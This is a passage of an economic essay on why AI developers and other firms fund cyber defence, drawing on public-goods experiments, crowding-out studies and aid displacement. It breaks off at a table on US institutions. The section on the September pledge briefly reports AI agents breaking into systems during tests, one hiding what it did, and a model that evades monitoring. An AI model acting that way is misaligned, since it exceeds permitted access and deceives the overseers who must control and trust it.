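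The years after Heartbleed are more worrying for anyone who relies on voluntary giving. The original pledges lasted three years, and in 2020 the Linux Foundation merged the initiative into the new Open Source Security Foundation. OpenSSL has since relied largely on selling support contracts to companies. Support is a private good, and selling it is a sensible way to fund a public one, but it ties the project's income to what paying customers want.

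Companies promised larger sums after new security scares. Meta and others promised the $10 million in October 2021, after a year of attacks through software suppliers. That December, a severe flaw called Log4Shell turned up in another widely used free library. In May 2022, Amazon, Ericsson, Google, Intel, Microsoft and VMware pledged more than $30 million towards a plan that would have cost about $150 million over two years.

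Amazon, Google and Microsoft donated in 2014, 2021, 2022 and March 2026. Others, including IBM, Intel and Meta, donated in some of the earlier rounds but not in the latest. This looks like Olson's pattern, in which the members with the most to gain pay for the rest, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft run the largest cloud computing businesses and their customers' systems are full of open-source code. The two new donors in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, sell models that can find flaws in that code.

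### Many signatures and few sums

On 27 August 2026 OpenAI published an open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, warning that AI-enabled attacks would soon become much more common. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, AWS, IBM, Mastercard and Visa among the signatories, and TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals group calling for greater cybersecurity protection against AI* reports that over 120 companies signed. The letter asks the companies that build the most advanced models for "significant funding", model access, training and practical support. It also asks governments to pay, starting with essential services that lack staff or money.

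The letter did not commit its signatories to anything, and SiliconANGLE noted that it contains no deadlines, spending pledges or measurable targets. OpenAI announced its $1 billion in subsidised access one week after the letter (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools*). Anthropic had announced its $35 million in credits six days before it. The programmes that Google and Anthropic opened in September and October offer tools and staff without a stated total value.

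Most of the more than 100 companies that signed do not develop frontier models, so the letter's request for funding was not addressed to them. The letter asks ordinary organisations to repair their own systems and security firms to help critical infrastructure use AI for defence. Only a handful of signatories were in the group it asked for significant funding, and several of those had already given something. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that the companies signed and then left OpenAI to pay.

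The letter does show that companies agree much more easily on a problem than on how to divide the cost. Signing costs nothing, and a signature is worth about the same whether 20 or 120 companies sign. A letter that set each developer's share of the cost would have been harder to sign, and a refusal would have revealed far more about free riding.

### What people do in laboratory games

Donor lists can't show how one company's gift changes another's. Economists have studied that question in the laboratory, usually with a game in which each member of a group receives some tokens, keeps as many as they like and puts the rest into a common account. A kept token might be worth 1 to its owner, while a token in the account is worth 0.3 to every member. In a group of ten, a token in the account is then worth 3 to the group but only 0.3 to the person who gave it. Each member therefore earns the most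 by giving nothing, even though the group earns the most when everyone gives everything.

In *Motives for Giving*, Ashley, Ball and Eckel reanalysed data from two well-known experiments of this kind. In the first, which Mark Isaac and James Walker published in 1988, 84 people played 20 rounds in groups of four or ten. In the second, by Andreoni, 80 people played ten rounds and changed groups after each one. In the opening round, players contributed an average of 44 percent of their tokens in the first experiment and 38 percent in the second. In both, contributions typically fell by about three percentage points per round. At that rate, a group that opened at 44 percent would give 17 percent in the tenth round.

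People also give when they cannot influence what others give. Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002), in *Private costs and public benefits*, had 32 students make ten decisions without learning what others had done. Average gifts ranged from 20 to 58 percent of the tokens, depending on what a gift cost the giver and how much it helped others. The prediction that everyone gives nothing is therefore wrong at first, but people give less as the game is repeated.

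The reanalysis is mainly of interest for how players reacted to one another. A player who cares only about the total should give less after seeing others give more, while a player who gives purely for the warm glow should not react at all. A player who wants to match the group should move towards its average, whether they started above or below it.

None of these descriptions fitted the players' behaviour. Players who had given more than the others in their group wanted to cut their next contribution by roughly 60 to 75 percent of the difference, while those who had given less showed no detectable tendency to catch up. Ashley and colleagues conclude that people dislike being worse off than the rest of their group much more than they dislike being better off.

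A lopsided reaction like this reduces contributions over time. Suppose one player gives 10 tokens and another gives 5. If the first player gives less each round to close 60 percent of the gap, and the second keeps giving 5, the gifts become 7 and 5, then 5.8 and 5, and the total falls from 15 towards 10.

People differ widely in ways the averages don't show. In 2001 Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr asked 44 students to state how much they would give for each possible average gift by the other three group members. About half were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more, although most of them gave somewhat less than the others did. Roughly 30 percent gave nothing, regardless of what the others gave. Most of the rest gave more as the others' average gift rose, but only up to a point, after which they gave less.

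This is consistent with the finding that players below the average do not catch up, because people who never give are below the average in almost every round and so strongly influence that result. Conditional cooperators start higher, see that others have given less and reduce their own contributions. A group can therefore contain many people who are willing to match what others give and still end up with very little in the common account.

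Ashley and colleagues also describe a study that sorted players by type. Groups of only people who reciprocate gave more than groups of free riders, and the difference grew when the players knew which type they were with. If companies resemble these players, knowing what the others have paid should affect how much each one gives. In March only AWS disclosed its share, so a donor cannot easily tell from public announcements whether it is paying more than its rivals, and one that is paying less is under no pressure to give more.

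The comparison with companies is limited because the players were anonymous, had equal numbers of tokens and risked only a few dollars. AI developers are few, very unequal and in the public eye, and a generous one may win customers from a stingy one. The decline in contributions is probably the laboratory result that applies best to developers, because it requires only that some donors keep giving little and that others resent giving more than those donors. The lapse of the Core Infrastructure Initiative would be consistent with this explanation, but fading attention could explain it equally well.

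### The order of the 2026 pledges

Besides wanting to match others, companies may give more after a rival does because they don't want to look worse. OpenAI's pledges fit that pattern best. It promised $10 million in credits in February, Anthropic promised up to $100 million in April, and OpenAI then promised $1 billion in September. A company that cared only about the total, and faced an unchanged threat, would have responded to Anthropic's programme by giving less.

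Anthropic's giving followed a less clear pattern. In January it committed $1.5 million over two years to the Python Software Foundation, which supports the Python programming language (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic invests $1.5 million in the Python Software Foundation*). It then contributed to the March grant, launched the large April programme and, in August, added a smaller one of $35 million. After OpenAI pledged $1 billion, Anthropic did not announce a larger figure but started the Cyber Mission, which outsiders cannot easily compare with OpenAI's pledge. OpenAI, by contrast, had raised its offer sharply after a rival's large pledge.

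The pooled fund Alpha-Omega provides another small piece of evidence. Google, Microsoft and AWS backed it early on, and Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub now back it too. The standard model predicts that existing donors will give less when new ones join. AWS instead gave an additional $2.5 million, but it did so as part of a joint announcement and may have agreed to give more only because the others were giving too.

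All of this would be stronger evidence if the threat had stayed the same. Suppose two developers each value total defence funding of G at 10 ln G, with both amounts in millions of dollars. The first gives 10, so the second gives nothing. Six months later attacks have become far more dangerous, and each developer values defence at 100 ln G. Each now wants total funding of 100, so if the second developer moves next, it gives 100 − 10 = 90. That is 10 less than it would have given without its rival's money, as the pure model predicts, but an observer who sees a gift of 10 followed by one of 90 would suspect a bidding war.

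The threat did grow during 2026, and donors cited it. AWS justified the March grant by saying that AI models were beginning to outpace human researchers at finding bugs, and mentioned more than 500 serious flaws that an Anthropic model had found in open-source software. In August three American security agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against a type of industrial controller found in water systems. The security company CrowdStrike found that in the first half of the year attackers began using 88 percent of newly published exploits within 48 hours.

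OpenAI also had its own reason to give. In July, during a test, one of its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) links the September pledge to the scrutiny that followed. If that scrutiny was the main cause, OpenAI might have promised the same amount without a contribution from Anthropic.

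Even the size of the increase is uncertain, because OpenAI has not disclosed the size of its discount. The September programme may cost it a hundred times as much as the February credits, or only twenty times as much. OpenAI's contribution clearly rose, but testing how strongly one donor reacts to another requires better figures than list prices.

Comparing what each programme protects avoids part of the problem. If developers treat one another's gifts as substitutes, they should protect different things, because a dollar does less good where a rival has already paid. For a few weeks they seemed to do this. Anthropic's August fund was for open-source software, and OpenAI's September programme was mainly for essential services. But in October Anthropic began to help power grids and water systems too, which overlaps heavily with OpenAI's programme. Anthropic's stated reason was that Glasswing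 had uncovered many flaws but had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

Such overlap is evidence against the idea that developers leave a job to whoever starts it first, but it doesn't prove that they are competing. Water systems and power grids may need so much help that $1 billion in credits still leaves plenty for a second donor to do, and the August warning gave both companies the same reason to help.

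A clearer test may come in March 2027, when OpenAI's commitment to frontline defenders is due to run out. OpenAI set that date in advance, so there is no particular reason to expect the threat to change at the same time. If OpenAI doesn't renew the programme and Anthropic then spends more on the same utilities, Anthropic was probably holding back because OpenAI was paying. If Anthropic instead spends less, competition with OpenAI was probably part of its reason for funding them.

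## Why do developers give, and does the motive matter?

If a water company repairs its software with OpenAI's credits, its customers are equally safe whether OpenAI wanted to stop attacks, win a client or recover from the July incident. But the motive still matters because it affects what the donor does when circumstances change.

Suppose two developers each spend $10 million a year on defending water systems. The first cares only about how well defended the systems are, while the second wants the utilities as customers. If the government starts contributing $5 million to the same work, the first may cut its gift by up to $5 million, but the second has little reason to cut. If engineers find that new pump controllers would protect more people than further code scanning, the first will pay for controllers, while the second will keep scanning because it doesn't sell controllers. The first will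 keep giving until the threat recedes, and the second until the utilities sign contracts or clearly never will. A developer that gave only to repair its reputation might stop sooner than either, once newspapers lost interest.

### Altruism and warm glow in the laboratory

Economists often infer why people give from how much they cut their gifts when a tax funds the same cause. A dollar-for-dollar cut (complete crowding out) suggests that donors care only about the cause's total funding, while a smaller cut suggests that they also get some satisfaction from giving itself (warm glow).

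Andreoni (1993), in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, tested this on 108 economics students, 72 of them in the main comparison. They played in groups of three, and each had seven tokens per round to keep or contribute. Given the payoffs, students who cared only about their own earnings would each contribute three tokens, while the group would earn the most if everyone contributed six. In the taxed version, two of each student's tokens went into the common account automatically, so self-interested students should have added one token each, for the same total of three.

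The taxed students cut their voluntary contributions by about 1.4 tokens instead of two, so the tax displaced 71.5 percent of its value. In the last round before students changed groups, when a generous contribution could no longer encourage the same partners to give, it displaced 84 percent. Both figures may be too low, because taxed students could not contribute less than two tokens in total, even if they wanted to.

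The students may also have cared about one another's winnings. In Andreoni's game, an extra token sometimes raised the giver's own earnings as well as the partners'. Bolton and Katok (1998), in *An experimental test of the crowding out hypothesis*, show that pure altruists could then settle on three, four or five tokens each, with or without the tax, so a gap between the taxed and untaxed versions would not have to come from warm glow.

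Bolton and Katok removed strategic interaction by having one student divide money with another, starting from either $18 and $2 or $15 and $5. A giver who cares only about the final division should give $3 less in the second case. The most common gift matched this prediction exactly, as students who wanted an equal split gave $8 from the first starting point and $5 from the second. Across all givers, though, crowding out was 73.7 percent, meaning that the average gift fell by less than $3. The evidence that crowding out was incomplete is fairly weak, because the result was statistically significant only after Bolton and Katok pooled two versions of the $15 task.

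The results depended heavily on wording. In an earlier experiment with the same sums, students gave much less when the instructions described a game between "Player A" and "Player B" than when they described a task of distributing money. Other laboratories have found anything from no crowding out to complete crowding out, and one team got both extremes by changing how it described the tax.

Part of that range may come from how much others were already giving. In *Why Do People Give?*, Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017) paired each of 85 students with a different child whose home had just suffered a serious fire. A foundation gave a fixed sum to buy the child books, and the student could add to it from a budget of $40 or $46. Nobody else gave the children books, so each student controlled the final amount. When the foundation's gift rose, the student's budget fell by the same amount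 in some comparisons, as it would under a tax, and stayed the same in others.

| Foundation's gift | Cut in the student's gift per extra dollar, if the student's own money falls by a dollar | Cut per extra dollar, if the student's own money is unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| rises from $4 to $10 | 97 cents | 64 cents |
| rises from $28 to $34 | 82 cents | 42 cents |

An experimenter who had tested only the smaller gifts would have concluded that the students were pure altruists. The fall from 97 to 82 cents is only marginally significant (p = 0.07), but the fall in the right-hand column is clearer (p = 0.013). That column also matches AI developers' situation more closely, because a rival's gift doesn't come out of a developer's own income.

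The explanation is that books, like most things, are worth less to a child who already has plenty. As others give more, concern for the child adds less to the case for another dollar, and the warm glow from a dollar stays the same. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues fitted the students' choices to

U = (1 − α − β) ln x + α ln G + β ln g

where x is what the student keeps, G is the total for the child and g is the student's own gift. They estimated α, the weight on altruism, at 0.594 and β, the weight on warm glow, at 0.021. Warm glow thus makes up about 3 percent of the two weights together. With these numbers a student who has $40 would give about $23 if others gave $4, about $15 if they gave $28 and about $4 if they gave $100. The gift would never fall below about $2, and that last $2 would be almost entirely for the warm glow.

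A developer that keeps giving to a cause that others already fund well may therefore have been mostly altruistic when the cause had little funding, because even a weak private motive is enough to explain its continued giving. People's motives also differ a great deal. Of the 85 students, 37 appeared to be pure altruists, 33 had both motives and eight gave only for the warm glow.

### From students to companies

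The students in the book experiment were anonymous unless they asked for an acknowledgement, so the experiment left out the opinions of customers, journalists and regulators, which may be the main thing a company gains by giving. The 3 percent figure therefore can't be used to estimate how much developers care about private returns. The reasoning applies to developers better than the figure does. Whatever the private return is, it should matter more in deciding whether to give another dollar when others have already paid for a lot of defence.

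The cause may matter too. In a 2014 draft of their paper, Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues cautioned that altruism may not motivate gifts to every kind of nonprofit. People feel more sympathy for a child who has lost a home than for a cryptography library.

Students also decide alone and spend their own money. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) uses a classification by Bénabou and Tirole that fits companies better. A company may give because giving raises its profits, because its customers, staff or investors want it to give on their behalf, or because its managers are spending shareholders' money on causes they personally favour. Giving on behalf of staff or investors should shrink when others give, as an altruist's gift does. Giving for profit should shrink only if other people's gifts make it less profitable. Giving to a founder's favourite cause could continue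 even if others gave and it became less profitable, but it might stop when the founder leaves.

### What companies gain from giving

Bertrand and colleagues looked for charitable giving that profits a company by pleasing politicians. They studied the charitable foundations of 324 large American companies from 1998 to 2014. For each company and each member of the House of Representatives, they counted how many of the issues the company lobbied on came before the member's committees. When that number rose, the company's foundation gave more to charities in the member's district. The company's political action committee, a fund for donations to candidates, also gave more to the member. Charities with a politician on the board were more than four times as likely to receive a grant as similar charities without one.

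Bertrand and colleagues estimated how much of company charity is political by comparing how strongly charity and campaign donations responded to shared issues. A 1 percent rise in their measure of shared issues went with a rise of 0.637 percent in campaign donations and 0.040 percent in charity. If campaign donations are entirely political, the ratio between these figures, 6.3 percent, is the political share of charity. Other versions of the calculation give a share as high as 15.9 percent. For 2014, 6.3 percent of company charity was about $1.13 billion, or 2.5 times what the political action committees gave to candidates in a year.

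Even by the highest estimate, most company giving has some other motive. But that estimate is an average over banks, retailers and manufacturers, and a developer facing new laws on its main product has more to gain from political goodwill than most of them. Outsiders would also find it hard to run the same test on developers, because American foundations have to list their grants in public tax returns but companies don't have to name the recipients of direct gifts, such as credits.

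Companies also give more after something has gone wrong. *Hacking corporate reputations* (Akey, Lewellen and colleagues, 2026) examined data breaches and about 2,700 other damaging events, such as pollution or labour scandals. Share prices fell by 1 to 1.5 percent around both kinds of event. In the working-paper version, which covers 287 breaches, breached companies then gave $700,000 to $1.49 million more to charity each year than unaffected ones, for four years. After the other events, the increase was $980,000 to $1.85 million a year. Political donations also rose, but advertising did not.

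The companies seemed to aim their spending at whoever was upset. They raised wages after a breach of employee records but not after a breach of customer records, and those with large government contracts increased their political donations the most. Four years is also longer than most scandals stay in the news, so giving meant to repair a reputation can continue after the coverage ends.

It is less clear whether such gifts pay for themselves. *Are the good spared?* (2023), a study of 230 breached firms, found that breaches hurt financial performance at firms with poor records on social responsibility, which suggests that a good record works like insurance. But some firms may have little reputational damage to repair. FDD's *Any Publicity is Good Publicity?* (2020), a think-tank memo, reports that brand power and familiarity rose by 13 to 22 percent at 43 firms after a breach of average size,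 although larger breaches cost more.

Evidence on staff is mixed too. In field experiments on two online job markets, Burbano (2016, *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*) found that workers asked for less pay after learning about an employer's social responsibility. This supports the idea that engineers might accept a pay cut to work for a generous developer. But List and Momeni (2021, *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*) hired more than 3,000 workers and found that a social responsibility programme led 20 percent more of them to shirk their main task. The workers seemed to feel that the good deed entitled them to behave worse elsewhere. Short online jobs differ greatly from a career at an AI developer, so neither result is a good guide to how large the effect would be there.

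### What credits cost the donor

Akey and colleagues treat donations as a sign of reputation repair because a donation normally doesn't change a firm's products. If a bank gives money to the opera, its banking services stay the same. That reasoning doesn't work for usage credits, because they are the developer's own product, and giving them away can recruit users as well as repair a reputation.

Credits also cost the donor something quite different from their list price. If the developer can get the computing capacity it needs, the cost is

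cost = L × [s + (1 − s) × b]

where L is the list value of the credits, s is the cost of running the model as a share of the list price, and b is the share of the use that the recipient would have bought anyway. The first term is the computing bill, and the second is the profit lost on sales that the gift replaces. Developers don't publish these figures, so the ones below are invented.

| Situation | Cost to the developer of $1 million in credits |
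|---|---|
| Idle computers, running costs 10 percent of list price, no sales lost | $100,000 |
| Rented computers, running costs 30 percent, no sales lost | $300,000 |
| Rented computers, running costs 30 percent, recipient would have bought a tenth anyway | $370,000 |
| No spare computers, so every credit displaces a paying customer | $1,000,000 |

If OpenAI gave away the whole $1 billion as free credits, this would cost it between $100 million and $1 billion, based on the same range. The cost would be lower if recipients paid part of the price or left credits unused.

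Later sales could reduce the cost further. Suppose a group of utilities uses the $1 million in credits that cost the developer $370,000, then buys $500,000 worth of access a year that it would not otherwise have bought. With running costs at 30 percent of revenue, the developer earns $350,000 a year from these sales and recovers the gift in a little over a year. Such sales are plausible because the utilities' staff will by then know the product and use it routinely. Once OpenAI's six-month programme ends, recipients who rely on the service must pay for it or stop using it.

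However, many of the recipients look like poor sales prospects. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) describes operators of critical infrastructure as having long lacked the budget, staff and time for security. A programme designed only to win customers would have started with large banks. OpenAI may expect governments to pay for the small utilities later, but its choice of recipients is some evidence against a purely commercial motive.

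Credits also steer defence towards work that the donor's model can do. According to Help Net Security, a utility can use Daybreak to review old code, analyse suspicious activity, find and rank flaws, and develop and test fixes. These uses are valuable, but a utility may need a second technician more, or equipment that separates the pumps from the office network. OpenAI's training and technical support help with the shortage of skills, but they don't pay anyone's salary. The effect is stronger between fields than within them, because access to a model cannot supply masks or clean the air in a hospital.

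Credits can still be better than cash for the recipients. In the example, $1 million in credits costs the developer $370,000. If the utilities value the credits at $500,000, they gain more from them than from a cheque that costs the developer the same amount. If they have nobody to act on the findings and value the credits at only $100,000, the cheque would be much better. A developer that cared only about defence would ask recipients which they preferred, while one that wanted users would have less reason to ask.

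### The timing of the September pledge

Suspicion about OpenAI's motive rests mainly on timing. According to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, the agent that broke into Hugging Face in July also tried to hide what it had done. OpenAI announced the $1 billion programme on 3 September, the same day as GPT-6 Astra, which it called its most capable model yet but said can at times try to evade human monitoring. Reuters also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time. A company in that position has reason to give credits, because they let it announce a large figure while spending little cash.

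Other dates support a different account. OpenAI first pledged credits in February, five months before the incident, and it had already offered help to utilities after the attacks on American water systems. In March, the OpenAI Foundation pledged $1 billion in grants. Fortune (2026) quotes its board chair, Bret Taylor, as saying that one aim was to help "make society resilient" as AI advances. However, most of the causes listed concern health, jobs and children rather than cyber defence.

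The product launch is especially hard to interpret. A developer might announce a gift on the same day as a new model to get publicity for the model, or because it worries about what more capable models would let attackers do, which is most urgent at launch. The date of an announcement also doesn't show when the company decided to give. OpenAI was hosting 300 security leaders at its headquarters that day, which may be enough to explain the date.

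Akey and colleagues could link donations to scandals because they compared hundreds of affected companies with similar unaffected ones. OpenAI is a single case, and Anthropic, the closest comparison, can't serve as the unaffected company. It also had models gain unauthorised access to real systems during tests, was planning a share sale and gave more in the autumn.

A rough calculation shows that the timing is weak evidence of motive. Suppose an observer starts out thinking that reputation and public safety are equally likely to be OpenAI's main motive, and that a large pledge in September was 60 percent likely if the motive was reputation and 40 percent likely if it was safety. After seeing the pledge, the observer should raise the probability of reputation from 50 to 60 percent. The timing would be strong evidence for reputation only if a developer worried about safety would have been unlikely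 to give then, which is hard to argue after the attacks on water systems.

OpenAI's next move is ambiguous in the same way. On 23 September it offered Ukraine's government access to Daybreak to protect civilian infrastructure. Ukraine clearly needs the help, as its national response team handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in 2025. But OpenAI announced the offer alongside the United Nations General Assembly, where many other potential government customers were present.

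### Why a self-interested gift can still be a good one

Defenders of company giving can accept the worst account of OpenAI's motive and still welcome the programme, because it makes the utilities' customers safer whatever the motive. Self-interest can also make a gift more dependable, since a developer that gives to win customers has little reason to stop when someone else starts funding the same work.

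This defence fails when what the donor gains harms the public. Bertrand and colleagues warn that if charity buys lenient rules, the harm from those rules may outweigh the good the charity does. If a developer protects 500 water systems and thereby avoids a law on testing its models, the public could be worse off even if all 500 systems are safer. Giving to win a customer does no comparable damage, although it may lock a small utility into one supplier. The important distinction is therefore between private returns that do the public little harm and those that weaken public control over developers.

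The developers give public-spirited reasons. OpenAI says that defenders have a "narrowing opportunity" to close security gaps before attackers find them, that no single company can protect every shared system, and that it is starting where the gap between responsibility and resources is greatest. Anthropic cites the risk that remained after Glasswing as the reason for its October programme. But companies that wanted only customers or goodwill would probably say the same things.

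OpenAI's claim that it is starting where the need is greatest can be compared with what it does. Utilities from 40 states and the District of Columbia came to its September meeting, and together they serve more than half of the American population. Help Net Security points out that this figure describes attendance at a meeting. Given how many people they serve, many of those utilities were probably large and not among those with the fewest resources. If OpenAI published how many credits small water systems had used by March 2027, and how many flaws they had fixed, outsiders could judge whether the help had gone where OpenAI said it was most needed.

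## Does company money displace public budgets?

A county that receives $100,000 worth of security help from an AI developer can cut its own security budget, leave it alone or add to it. Economists have written much more about how private donors respond to government funding than about how governments respond to private gifts. Nobody appears to have measured how AI developers' gifts affect public budgets, so the best evidence comes from American charities, foreign aid for health, and experiments on support for environmental laws.

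### When governments give and donors react

*Government support and charitable donations* (De Wit and Bekkers, 2017) reviews earlier estimates of how private gifts change when governments give more. About two-thirds of the estimates show gifts falling, and the rest show them rising. In experiments, private gifts fell by 64 cents for each extra dollar of government support, while in other data they rose by 6 cents. Part of the difference may come from how much donors know about the government support. A student in a laboratory reads about the tax that funds the support in the instructions, but few people who give to a food bank know the size of its government grant.

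Charities also react to grants, by fundraising less. Andreoni and Abigail Payne followed more than 8,000 charities and found that a government grant of $100,000 lowered private gifts by about $75,000. Reduced fundraising accounted for at least 70 percent of that drop.

An organisation that receives a large company gift may put less effort into applying for public grants or defending its budget before a legislature. Its public funding would then fall even if no official had decided that the gift made public money unnecessary.

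### American charities

In *Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants*, Heutel (2014) tested whether government grants affect private donations and whether private donations affect government grants. He used the tax returns of about 29,000 American charities from 1998 to 2003, in fields such as housing, food and employment. Heutel knew of no earlier study that had used data on individual charities to test whether private donations displace government grants.

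A simple comparison of donations and grants would be misleading because both may rise for the same reason. A recession, for example, makes food banks busier, which may lead both donors and governments to give more. Heutel therefore used membership dues, which move with donations but which officials have no reason to care about. Members pay dues for private benefits such as a magazine or cheaper tickets, and charities with many members tend to receive more of both dues and donations. If grants change along with the part of donations that dues predict, the donations are probably the cause.

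The estimates fairly consistently showed that an extra dollar of government grants raised private donations by 10 to 30 cents, although many fell just short of statistical significance. The effect was larger for young charities and disappeared for the oldest ones. This fits the idea that donors learn something from a grant when they don't yet know the charity well.

The results for private donations were inconclusive. Four of Heutel's six estimates suggested that donations displace government grants, at rates between 30 cents and $1.70 per dollar, but only one of the four was statistically significant. The other two suggested that donations increase grants, and both were significant. Dues also predicted donations only weakly, which makes all six estimates unreliable. Heutel concluded that there was no evidence of an effect, but estimates that vary this much can't rule out a large one.

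Even a precise estimate of zero displacement for these charities would be weak evidence about national cyber defence. An official who gives grants to hundreds of shelters probably doesn't follow each one's donations, whereas one who funds a single national centre for sharing threat information knows who else pays for it and can cut its grant in response.

### Health aid and governments' own spending

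Researchers have studied more thoroughly what governments in poorer countries do with their own health budgets when donors send money for health. Lu, Schneider and colleagues (2010), in *Public financing of health in developing countries*, studied 111 countries from 1995 to 2006. They subtracted the aid each government received from its total health spending and treated the remainder as the government's own money. They then estimated how that remainder changed with aid, allowing for the size of the economy, total government spending, HIV rates and debt relief.

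Lu and colleagues found that each dollar of aid given to a government was associated with a fall of at least 43 cents in its own health spending. They calculate that, if the fall is 43 cents, donors have to give $1.75 to raise government health spending by $1. By contrast, aid to charities and other bodies outside government was associated with higher government spending, though the researchers did not identify a reason for this.

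The newest estimates are smaller. Federspiel and Borghi (2026), in *Aid, debt, International Monetary Fund conditionalities and domestic health financing*, studied 105 countries from 2005 to 2019 and found that a 1 percent rise in health aid through governments lowered the governments' own health spending the following year by 0.026 percent. The table converts this into dollars using the average levels in their data, which is only a rough guide because aid varies so much between countries.

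| Study | Change in government's own health spending per extra dollar of aid it receives | Change per extra dollar of aid to bodies outside government |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, short run | −$0.43 to −$0.46 | +$0.58 to +$0.69 |
| Lu and colleagues, long run | −$1.01 to −$1.14 | +$1.36 to +$1.72 |
| Federspiel and Borghi, after one year | about −$0.16 | no detectable effect |
| Federspiel and Borghi, long run | about −$0.52 | no detectable effect |

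Federspiel and Borghi found an effect when they measured spending as a share of the economy, but it disappeared when they measured spending per person. They describe displacement as modest and think donors should worry about it less.

The 2010 study led to a long debate. Lu and colleagues acknowledged large gaps in their data. More than a third of the World Health Organization (WHO) figures were missing, so the team had to estimate them. Countries often reported different figures to the WHO and the International Monetary Fund. Of the $19 billion in health aid that donors paid out in 2006, Lu and colleagues could trace only $5.7 billion to particular countries.

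The economist David Roodman objected to the claim that aid caused governments to spend less on health. A country that spends little on health may attract more aid for that reason, which would produce the same pattern in the data. Lu and colleagues used a statistical method that should remove this problem, but their analysis began to fail a standard test when Roodman reran it with changes designed to expose its weaknesses. Roodman explains in the Center for Global Development's *The Aid Fungibility Debate and Medical Journal Peer Review* (2012) that the correlation between aid and lower spending may well be real, but its cause is uncertain.

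Another criticism, from Rajaie Batniji and Eran Bendavid, was that a few unusual countries had produced the result. They withdrew their essay after finding that they had reported the wrong statistical model. The correct model gave an effect about as large as the original, they wrote in *Retraction* (2012).

Van de Sijpe (2013), in *The fungibility of health aid reconsidered*, raised an accounting problem that also matters for gifts of AI. Some aid is never recorded in the recipient government's accounts. Suppose a health ministry spends 100 of its own money, and a donor pays 20 directly to foreign consultants who advise the ministry. The ministry's accounts show spending of 100. A researcher who records the 20 as aid to the government and subtracts it will conclude that the ministry spends only 80 of its own money, as if it had cut its budget by 20, when it has cut nothing. Under assumptions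 about such aid that Van de Sijpe considers plausible, displacement is limited at most.

Dieleman, Graves and Hanlon, in *The fungibility of health aid*, replied with four more years of data and 23 more countries. They accepted that aid outside government budgets should be analysed separately, but still found that aid given to governments significantly displaced their own health spending. Some displacement therefore seems likely when donors' money passes through a treasury. The evidence that governments cut their own spending by the full amount of the aid is much weaker.

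### What health aid suggests about credits

Most health aid comes from other governments, and the recipients are much poorer than American states or utilities, so the rates in the table don't apply to AI developers. The reasons the rates differ between kinds of aid are more useful.

AI developers mostly give usage credits, training and engineers' time. The closest thing in the aid data is technical assistance, in which a donor supplies experts instead of money. CSAE's *Fungibility and off-budget aid* reports Van de Sijpe's finding that such assistance displaced little public spending on health or education. A finance ministry can move cash from clinics to roads, but donated expertise frees up money only if the ministry was already paying for similar advice.

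In *Considerations in Assessing the Evidence and Implications of Aid Displacement* (2013), Batniji and Bendavid suggest that displacement is more likely when aid pays for something the government already funds than when it extends an existing programme. They mention a study of Rwanda, Honduras and Thailand, whose governments spent more of their own money on HIV as donors' HIV funding grew.

A defender can't cut more than it already spends, so its current budget sets a rough upper limit on how much spending a gift can displace. If a small water system spends $5,000 a year on security, a $50,000 gift can displace at most a tenth of its value in current spending. A county that spends $2 million could offset the whole gift. The small system might still drop a plan to spend more next year, but gifts to the recipients with the least money should displace the least. OpenAI says it wants to reach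 these recipients.

Displaced money can still be useful. Batniji and Bendavid cite research in which aid that governments had in effect moved to other purposes did no worse for growth or infant survival than aid that stayed where donors intended. But if a developer funds a town's code scanning and the town spends the savings on repairing its water mains, the gift has in effect paid for the repairs, and the town's software is no safer than before.

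The most worrying result in this literature is that governments may not restore their own spending when gifts stop. Lu and colleagues assumed that a fall in aid has the opposite effect to a rise. Dieleman and Hanlon estimated the two effects separately for 119 countries in *Measuring the displacement and replacement of government health expenditure* (2014). They found that rises in aid displaced government spending, but they could not detect any replacement of that spending when aid fell.

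If local governments behave the same way, a temporary gift could leave them worse protected than no gift at all. A town that spends $50,000 on security might receive $10,000 worth of free help and cut its own spending to $45,000. It would have $55,000 worth of protection during the gift, but if its budget stayed at $45,000 afterwards, it would have $5,000 less than before the gift. OpenAI wants defenders to use its $1 billion within six months, which may be too short for many budgets to change, since most governments set them once a year. A programme that lasted several years would carry more of this risk.

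However, Dieleman and Hanlon's estimate for falling aid is imprecise. Its confidence interval, −0.67 to 1.17, includes both no replacement and complete replacement, so the study doesn't establish whether governments replace the lost money.

### Support for new laws

Public spending and regulation both depend on how much voters and officials want the government to act. In experiments on environmental issues, Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz found that voluntary action by companies can weaken that demand (*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*).

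The 2017 working paper reports the effect only when nearly all companies in an industry took part, while the version published a year later says it was strongest when all of them did.

AI developers' giving doesn't clearly meet the condition of near-universal participation. Meta and Apple did not join the March grant, and most programmes have a single donor. The August open letter looked more like a joint effort, and OpenAI now says more than 150 organisations support it. But the letter was a request for government spending, so it should have increased demand for public action, at least among people who read it.

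These experiments measured support for environmental laws, which cost the companies they cover far more than they cost the treasury. Voters who stop demanding a strict law might still support a larger budget for water security. The evidence is also thin. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, a later study of the same subject, notes that there had been little research on whether private programmes change voters' preferences. The experiments make it plausible that company giving eases political pressure, but they don't show that it has reduced any budget.

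### Three American institutions

More direct evidence comes from three American institutions that had trouble with federal funding in 2025 and have since worked, or sought to work, with AI developers.

| Institution | Federal money | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) | Government cut funding in March 2025 and ended it on 30 September 2025 | OpenAI announced a pilot on 3 September 2026 |
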